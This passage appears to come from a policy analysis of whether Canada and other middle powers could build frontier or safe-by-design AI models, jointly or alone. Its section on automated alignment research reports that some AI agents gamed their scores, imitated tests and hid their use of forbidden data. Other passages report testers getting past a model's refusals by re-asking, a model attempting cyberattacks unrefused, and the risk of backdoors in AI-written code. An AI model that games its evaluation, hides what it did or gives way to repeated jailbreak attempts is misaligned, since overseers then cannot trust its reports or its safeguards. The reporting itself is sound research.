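Canada has paid to attract AI researchers since 2017. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025) puts federal spending on the country's AI research strategy at C$742 million. Part of this money supports university chairs through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. More than 125 researchers have held these chairs, including over 50 from abroad. About 250 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from the three national AI institutes complete internships each year.

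The chairs show that public money can bring good professors to Canada, but not how many of those professors' students stay in the country, which matters more to a national laboratory. Bengio addressed his October letter to "the researchers I trained", so presumably at least some of his students work for the companies he wants people to leave.

The government also plans to spend C$1 billion over 13 years to recruit exceptional foreign researchers to universities, in all fields and not only AI. That is C$77 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on its employees in three days. A university is also the wrong place to learn how to run a training job on 100,000 chips. Supporters of a national laboratory can fairly argue that graduates will keep leaving until someone in Canada offers them that kind of work.

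Leicht recommends fast-tracked visas for recruits, which cost almost nothing and would remove a source of delay but would not close a pay gap of millions of dollars. The American export order of June 2026 may have done more to help middle powers recruit than any visa could, because it showed Anthropic's Canadian researchers in San Francisco that the US government could bar them from the models they worked on.

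### Falling behind without the best agents

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Leicht expects them to outnumber human workers at a frontier developer in 2027, with people mainly supplying ideas and attending meetings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

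A laboratory with weaker AI agents would do research more slowly and take longer to build better agents. Suppose a leader's internal agents make its researchers three times as productive, while the agents a newcomer can buy only double its researchers' output. With equal staff and chips, the newcomer would need a year to make the progress the leader makes in eight months. It would fall four months further behind each year, in addition to any delay from a smaller budget. If the leader's advantage in agents grew, the gap would widen faster.

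Chips limit this effect. If half of a research project's time goes into waiting for training runs, even agents that wrote code instantly could at most double its speed. The leader's agents would then be worth less than the example suggests, and a newcomer with plenty of chips could keep up more easily.

Providers can also refuse to help. Leicht reports that Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and he thinks competitors might do the same. Such a limit is hard to enforce when a customer asks for help with ordinary software, but a national laboratory training a large model would be easy to identify. Leicht's project would rely on foreign agents only until it had its own. He hopes OpenAI might sell access as a way to distinguish itself from Anthropic, or a company might let the project run agents on the project's own chips.

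### What purchased agents can do

The agents already on sale might help a small laboratory more than a large one, because a small laboratory has fewer people. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available to foreign customers during the June cut-off.

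The agents had ten faults to correct in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received a score and tried again.

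The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

Raising a model's honesty score from 60% to 80%, for instance, closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. This meant an agent could not win by fitting its method to a single test. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

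The top method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

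Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not including the chips, while a single idea from a human researcher could cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the humans. Each person submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The experiment shows that many scored attempts can beat one careful guess, but a person with the same number of attempts might have won.

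Most of the experiments used models with two to seven billion weights, which is encouraging for LawZero because those sizes are within the range it plans to train from scratch. At $4 an hour per agent, US$10 million, roughly the cost of eight Anthropic employees, would keep about 285 agents running day and night for a year. The agents could try hundreds of ways to label data or generate explanations, though each attempt would also need time on a chip.

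The agents did well because they had a reliable score to improve. LawZero could give them one for some of its questions, such as whether a model trained only on chemists' claims can predict measurements that researchers have withheld. It has no such score for judging whether a politician was lying or whether a large Predictor contains a rare and dangerous error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks like these, automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe model.

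Some agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded about 38 (2.4%), though their monitoring may have missed other cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test or hid their use of forbidden data.

This problem is especially awkward for LawZero because Bengio fears backdoors in code written by AI. If LawZero used Claude to write the software that trains Scientist AI, its staff would have to check that software themselves or find another way to verify it. If 40 employees checked the work of 285 agents, each would have to review the output of about seven agents running around the clock.

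## How close smaller actors have come to the frontier

The best evidence on whether a country could build a frontier model is the record of the smaller developers that have tried. Two American newcomers, Anthropic and xAI, reached the frontier within about three years of starting. Several Chinese companies are a few months behind the frontier. In mid-2026 the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, observed that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland had all invested billions in domestic AI, but none had produced a model that performed as well as the leading American or Chinese ones.

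### Measuring the distance

Most comparisons express the distance as a lag in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it:

lag = today's date − date on which a closed model first reached that score

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so lags measured on release day make followers look closer than they usually are.

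A lag in months also depends on how one converts points into time. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, according to Epoch AI. There are at least four ways to express those eight points in months:

- Four months, if an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better. Epoch AI resamples its test results at random many times and recalculates the scores. An open-weight model has caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.
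- Six months, if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.
- Seven months, at the frontier's average speed of 14 points a year since September 2024, which Epoch AI also calculated (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7).
- Eight and a half months, if the yardstick is OpenAI, which took that long to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a similar distance.

The measured gap also depends on the test questions, because developers can tune a model to public tests but not to questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI cites the same problem as one reason its own estimate may be too low.

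Indices can also rank models differently. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index in October. In the same week, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

A more concrete measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubles about every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a closed model can handle 12-hour tasks,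 an open-weight model released at the same time would handle tasks of about seven hours.

The length of tasks that open-weight models can complete has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up with the frontier in about 11 months. This forecast is doubtful because developers who are behind learn partly from the leaders and may slow down as they get closer.

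| What the comparison covers | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model on the same index | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 or 6 months |
| All Chinese models on Epoch AI's index since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
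| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, British tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The figures for all Chinese models come from Epoch AI, which also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For most general purposes, the public gap between the best followers and the frontier is roughly three to seven months, and it is longer for unfamiliar or specialised work.

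### The leaders' unreleased models

All these estimates leave out models that the leading laboratories keep internal. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use only. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on interviews with more than two dozen sources to report that, by November, employees at both companies feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

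The public gap therefore understates the real one, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Anthropic's Mythos line gives a rough idea. The British government's testers had results from Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the public could not use a model from that line until Fable 5 in June. Adding those two months to K3.1 Pro's 93 days would put Moonshot about five months behind. But Moonshot also finishes its models before it publishes them, so the true adjustment is the difference between the two companies' delays.

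If the leaders released fewer of their models, smaller actors could catch up with the best public model while falling further behind the best internal ones. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic kept every model after Claude Fable 5.2 for internal use. A national laboratory that matched Fable 5.2 a year later would top the public rankings and still be a year or more behind. A government that sets its laboratory a target should account for this, particularly because the leaders use their internal models to develop the next ones.

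### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows how much a follower's measured performance can change when an outsider chooses the test. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. The model had 2.8 trillion weights, far more than any earlier open-weight model. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

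A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test has two main parts.

The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The testers tell the model about a flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage: crashing the program, reading and changing its memory, taking over the order in which the program runs instructions, and finally running any code the attacker likes.

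The second, called The Last Ones, is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The testers estimate an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
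| Flaws on which it ran code of its choice, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

In the test, the American models ran without their safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between K3 and an ordinary Anthropic account would therefore find a smaller difference than the table suggests, and might even get more help from K3.

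Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. They base K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wider margin of error than those of other models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 5% of the time, so K3's single complete attack gives only a rough idea of its reliability. The average number of steps is better evidence because it uses information from every attempt.

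Even with these caveats, K3 was clearly behind in hacking, and by more than its general scores would suggest. On Raschka's measure it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of American models whose safeguards block requests to write attacks, it would have collected few examples of attacks, but nobody has shown that this happened.

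Another possible explanation is that K3 was catching up with older frontier models just as stronger ones appeared. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, found that on 70 short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on the network attack it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But all the models GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen.

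### Chinese companies: close behind on small training runs

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 shows that a follower can train a good model cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That would cost about $11 million at 40% utilisation and October's rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100. K2.5 was released in January 2026 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times as many.

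Better algorithms explain part of the difference. At a sixfold improvement per year, the six and a half months between the two releases would account for a factor of about 2.7, which leaves a factor of more than 30 to explain. Moonshot may have used its chips more cleverly or learned from other companies' models, and xAI may have used a lot of computing power for little gain. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Grok 4 as speculative, so the true ratio could be much smaller.

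The final training run is only part of what these companies spend. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, spent $216 million on research computing in a year, but Canada or Germany could afford even that.

Woodward and Rogoyski recall the claim, in an internal Google memo leaked in 2023, that leading AI laboratories had "no moat" to keep competitors out. The progress of Chinese companies partly supports this claim. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used DeepSeek's famous R1 model for economically valuable work, but Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

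Smaller actors have not overtaken the leaders, and the evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026, but the British institute's hacking tests showed the gap shrinking. *Against Comparative Advantage* expects open-weight developers to remain behind because the leaders can learn from how millions of customers use their models and can buy exclusive rights to the best training environments (practice tasks for reinforcement learning). A national laboratory with few customers would have the same disadvantages.

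### Companies that joined the race

The table lists the resources of eight companies and how far behind the frontier they were. The training compute figures and index scores come from Epoch AI.

| Company (year founded) | Money or computing power | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | $9.7 billion spent in 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, first on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in December 2026 | None |
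| xAI (2023) | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations for one model | Grok 4, July 2025 | About level with the leaders at release |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | About $3 billion raised in its first year | No product in that year | Cannot be measured |
| Moonshot (2023) | About 6 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Z.ai (2019) | $216 million on research computing in one year | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months on hacking, October 2026 |
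| DeepSeek (2023) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s for the final run of its V3 model | R1, January 2025 | 130 days at release |
| Mistral (2023) | €1.7 billion funding round in 2025 | Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | 13 months at release |
| Cohere (2019) | $435 million raised by about 2023, then up to C$1.6 billion from Canada | Models for businesses and governments | Behind the strongest American models |

Anthropic is the most encouraging case for people who want a safety-minded developer at the frontier. Former OpenAI staff, including people who had worked on GPT-3, founded it in 2021, so its founders already knew how to run a large training project. About three years later, in March 2024, its Claude 3 Opus topped a popular public ranking. By then Anthropic had raised billions of dollars, far more than Cohere.

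A government trying to repeat this would start further behind, because the leaders' computing budgets have grown so much since then. Anthropic could also raise more money as its sales grew, whereas a national laboratory would have to keep asking parliament for funding.

xAI got to the frontier faster. Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models available. At October 2026 rental prices and 40% utilisation, its training would have cost about $950 million. But OpenAI released GPT-5 only 29 days later. It scored almost three points higher, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about an eighth of the computing power, although that figure is speculative too. Musk showed that a newcomer with enough money could catch up in a little over two years. Staying level was harder.

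Money and chips do not guarantee a frontier model, even for an established company. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, and in December 2026 it released Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Safe Superintelligence is the newcomer whose stated purpose comes closest to building a safe-by-design frontier model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence. Investors have since backed other untested methods. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised more than $1 billion, though Ineffable had no product and AMI had no plans to earn revenue, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Their fundraising suggests that a respected founder can fund early research without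 government money, but it doesn't show how well their models will work.

Mistral, in Paris, started with experienced researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind. Its Mixtral 8x22B scored 121 on Epoch AI's index in April 2024, five points below GPT-4 from March 2023, for which OpenAI had used about nine times as much computing power. Mistral has since raised large sums by European standards, but its whole €1.7 billion funding round in 2025 would have covered about ten weeks of Anthropic's spending that year.

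Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known language model company, in 2026. *Against Comparative Advantage* presents the purchase as an example of the mergers to expect when domestic companies struggle to compete with American ones. The merged company has more staff and customers, but combining two companies behind the frontier does not in itself bring either closer to it.

### National programmes

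Most public programmes are newer and smaller than the leading companies, so their results are weak evidence of what a large, sustained programme could achieve.

| Country | Money or computing power | Result | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About ₩530 billion (US$380 million) | LG's K-EXAONE, January 2026 | About 9 months at release, judging by LG's own tests |
| Switzerland | About 4,000 chips in a public supercomputer | Apertus, September 2025 | More than 15 months at release |
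| United Arab Emirates | 2.4 × 10²³ operations | Falcon-40B, May 2023 | 22 index points below GPT-4 |
| India | AI programme of about US$1.2 billion | Sarvam AI's 105-billion-weight model, February 2026 | No Indian model level with the leaders by mid-2026 |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion (US$6.5 billion) planned over five years | National programme under way | No Japanese model level with the leaders by mid-2026 |
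| Britain | Isambard-AI supercomputer | Lumen Sovereign, announced in June 2026 | Nothing to measure at its announcement |

#### South Korea's contest

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry picked five teams to build models from scratch, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It said it would eliminate some teams at regular reviews, and in January 2026 it dropped two. One of them, Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, had used trained weights from Alibaba for the part of its model that processes images.

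LG's team, which came first, reported that its K-EXAONE model scored slightly higher on average than Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025. Epoch AI gives that Qwen model 146 points, a level the frontier had passed with o3 in April 2025. If LG's choice of tests was fair, that would put K-EXAONE about nine months behind the frontier. This is a respectable result for a programme only five months old, although LG had been training language models for years.

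The 95% target is easier to reach than it sounds. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 96% of GPT-5.5's points on Epoch AI's index despite being months behind, and even GPT-4, from 2023, scores 80%. These percentages mean little because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Taxpayers would learn more from a target expressed in months behind the frontier, or in tasks the model must complete.

#### Switzerland's Apertus

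Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus for a different purpose. They published the weights, training data and code, which Mozilla praises as real public ownership. The largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb (6 × weights × tokens). That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a far stronger model released less than five months later.

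On its makers' general language tests, Apertus was roughly level with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Even the much larger Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at that time, which puts Apertus more than 15 months behind.

The Swiss team therefore had enough computing power for the final training run of a much better model, but it lacked Moonshot's long series of experiments and extensive reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. It also accepted limits that a commercial developer might not, such as leaving out text from websites that had opted out of AI training. These limits caused some of the lag, and a safe-by-design project would have to make its own choices about data.

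#### The Gulf states and Britain

The United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. But OpenAI had used almost 90 times as much computing power, and Falcon scored 104 points, far below GPT-4's 126. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN based its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. This gave it a usable Arabic model without the cost of training one from scratch.

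Britain's main attempt is Lumen Sovereign, a model planned by Cosine, a company barely three years old. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and eight other companies had signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it. Such memoranda usually don't oblige anyone to pay. On the same occasion the prime minister, Keir Starmer, pledged £400 million for British-controlled computing power, but not specifically for Cosine.

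Cosine plans to train Lumen on Isambard-AI. If Cosine had all 5,400 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as Kimi K2.5 needed. So the machine is large enough to train a model some distance behind the frontier. But Cosine would have to share it with other researchers and would also need time for experiments.

### What the successful developers had in common

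Anthropic and xAI both had billions of dollars early on and hired people who had already trained leading models, and they released one model after another. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had much less money, but they also kept training new models, and they could build on published research and sometimes on the answers of American models.

The projects that fell further behind lacked at least one of these. Cohere had experienced researchers but much less money than Anthropic. Falcon-40B's training run was small, and the Swiss team had the chips but not a large research programme. Several governments wanted things that do not require a frontier model, such as good support for their own language, so it would be unfair to call those projects failures.

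These conditions seem necessary but may not be sufficient. Amazon has money, chips and experienced staff, yet its best open-weight model is still six months behind, though companies may keep better models closed. No middle-power government has yet sustained all these conditions for several years, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if one did.

The sample is also very small. Two newcomers reached the frontier, both American and both founded by 2023, so nobody can say how much each advantage contributed. The tables omit companies that failed early and disappeared. The national record is no more conclusive, because even if each of the six countries listed by the United States Studies Centre had a one-in-four chance of matching the leaders, there would still be about an 18% chance that all six failed.

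### None of these models is safe by design

No developer in these tables has produced a model using a safe-by-design approach. Anthropic takes safety seriously but trains its models conventionally. Apertus is open to inspection, which helps outsiders find its faults, but its training objective is also conventional.

The Chinese followers have put less effort into safety than into capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the same imbalance across open-weight models generally. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the British institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes for K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

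LawZero could still find that its method reduces capability only slightly, or even improves it. But there is no earlier project from which to estimate how far behind the frontier a safe-by-design model would be. The nearest precedents are conventional models from middle powers, the best of which were at least about nine months behind. Developers of a safe-by-design national model would have to overcome whatever held those models back while also learning a new way to train.

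## Building a model jointly with other countries

If no middle power can sustain a frontier laboratory alone, several could build one together. Proposals range from a research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a government-owned company with a budget of about $500 billion, proposed by Leicht. In all of them, countries would pool money, chips and staff. The proposals differ on whether the United States should join, who controls the finished model and what safety rules apply.

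*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that training is the cost worth sharing. It compares training to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and inference to printing copies. Ten countries that split a $2 billion research programme equally would pay $200 million each, and each could use the whole model but would pay for its own inference. The comparison is slightly too simple, because developers also run their models heavily during research. But that cost doesn't depend on the number of member countries either, so sharing it still saves each country money.

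### The Blueprint's feasibility argument

The essay summarises the *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Abecassis, Bengio and 27 colleagues published in November 2025. The *Blueprint* argues that mid-sized economies can reach the frontier if they pool their computing power, researchers and data.

By one count, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The count covered only known clusters, so these partners' true total was probably higher. At 40% utilisation, 79,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about 37 days, so the partners could have trained a model of roughly frontier size if they had used all these chips for that long. Keeping up with the United States would have been much harder, because it had almost 14 times as many chips for experiments and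 for training the next model.

The *Blueprint* also projects what a newcomer would have to spend. It starts from xAI's estimated costs in 2025 and assumes that the cost of the leading training run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and the cost of the leading chip cluster by a factor of 1.9.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
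| Leading chip cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The figure in the first row may be too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and 10²⁶ would cost about $190 million on rented H100s. The figure in the second row is too low as a budget for the whole project, because a leading laboratory uses several clusters. Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is 13 to 15 times the 2028 figure. The *Blueprint* warns that its projections are unreliable and that staying competitive takes continuous research. On its numbers, the partners could probably afford one frontier model, but it is less certain that they could afford the next three.

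Much of the computing power had been promised but not yet built. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five EU gigafactories by 2027 and valued the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories under a €30 billion plan, but only about €1 billion was committed (Alina Maria Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026). The target date had slipped to mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, 2026). The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026), so a multinational laboratory would probably have to rent time on these machines alongside other customers.

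On talent, the *Blueprint* points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total would include a Canadian who has spent 20 years at Google in California. It also ranks researchers by citations, which are a weak guide to who can run a large training job. The figure shows that many leading researchers have ties to middle powers, but not how many would move.

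The argument about data is more modest and more convincing. Most training text is public, and the expensive part is paying experts to write and check examples. Ten countries could share that cost, and some could add data that American companies lack, such as health records, if their privacy laws allowed it.

#### Training across several sites

The partners' chips are in different countries, which makes them harder to use together. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, that means exchanging about two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If the calculations for each step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle 94% of the time.

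Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes. With 100 steps between exchanges, the chips in this example would wait only 14% of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the merged model may learn less from each step.

The *Blueprint* cites a project between the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as proof that countries can already pool computing power this way. But the OECD essay, which also praises the project, says that the project "will focus" on these techniques, so it is better evidence of interest than of success. In a more cautious article from August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both worked on the *Blueprint*, write that distributed training has matured quickly since 2023 but that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models.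 They add that distributed training lets Europe combine the chips it has but does not increase their number.

A partnership might not need distributed training at first. A single gigafactory could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, and most experiments are much smaller. The partners would need to train across borders if a run became too large for the largest site, or if every government insisted on using its own machines.

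Abecassis and colleagues conclude that a partnership between countries is the only affordable way to combine frontier models with sovereignty. They compare it with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national companies. The comparison is biased toward the partnership, because it judges the partnership by what it would achieve if it worked and the alternatives by their present faults.

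### Who would join and who would decide

| | *Blueprint* | Leicht | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mid-sized economies, starting with a founding group | EU, Canada and Australia | United States, democratic allies and leading AI companies |
| Budget | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | About $500 billion over four years | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 |
| Legal form | For the founders to choose | Company, at first owned mostly by governments | Public-private partnership |
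| Who decides on release | Founding members | Not specified | US government, after consulting allies |
| Where the chips are | A few core sites in member countries | Several member countries | United States |
| Safety rule | General commitment to responsible development | Whatever limits the governments insist on | Risk assessments and tests before, during and after training |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the American-led version, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The F-35's foreign partners belong to tiers based on how much they pay, and their tier determines how much technology they receive, which subcontracts they can bid for and when they get their aircraft. In the AI version, allies would contribute money, talent, energy and their positions in the chip supply chain, and Washington would make the final decisions.

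Belfield ranks a joint project against a private and a purely national one on seven qualities. The joint project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking is his own judgement, and recent events count against parts of it. When the US government began restoring access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, it approved only American institutions. Belfield himself recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project and were then shut out of decisions and denied the atomic bomb.

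Leicht leaves the United States out and keeps the core group small. Like an American laboratory, the company would have founders with wide powers. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior politician or official with a staff who understand the technology. The czars would tell the company when it was about to cross a political red line, and warn governments that were getting in its way. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights.

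Bengio has in mind a narrower project than the one proposed in the *Blueprint* he co-wrote. It would be a coalition of democracies, bound by treaty, that might include Canada, Britain and the EU. If the coalition built Scientist AI at full scale, its main safeguard would be the training objective. The other designs rely on tests, oversight and good intentions, and Leicht explicitly recommends conventional training. A multinational model would therefore be safe by design only if its founders wrote that requirement into the agreement.

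European proposals often cite CERN or Airbus, which suit different purposes. CERN's member states pay annual contributions, broadly in proportion to national income, and the laboratory publishes its results. Airbus sells a product and has to satisfy customers. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations presents its "CERN for AI" proposal as its work on Europe's lack of home-grown trustworthy AI.

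Belfield considers CERN a poor precedent for frontier models because rival countries can share particle physics results, which have few military uses. That objection is much weaker for small Scientist AI experiments, which LawZero could publish without giving anyone a military capability. A CERN-like body would suit that research, and an Airbus-like company would suit a frontier model whose revenue has to fund the next one.

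### What governments have set up so far

| Project | Members | Resources | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Seven EU states, with the European Commission | More than €1 billion to start, plus public computing time | Non-profit laboratory for long-term research |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | EU | Up to 2.5% of EU supercomputing capacity for a year | One open-source model in 24 languages |
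| Canada–Germany technology alliance | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million for LawZero | Scientist AI research |

Heads of state and government launched EFAI, a frontier AI research laboratory, in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, pledged €800 million over five years. That would cover less than two months of Anthropic's staff bill. The states plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year and to use an EU legal form for joint digital projects. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

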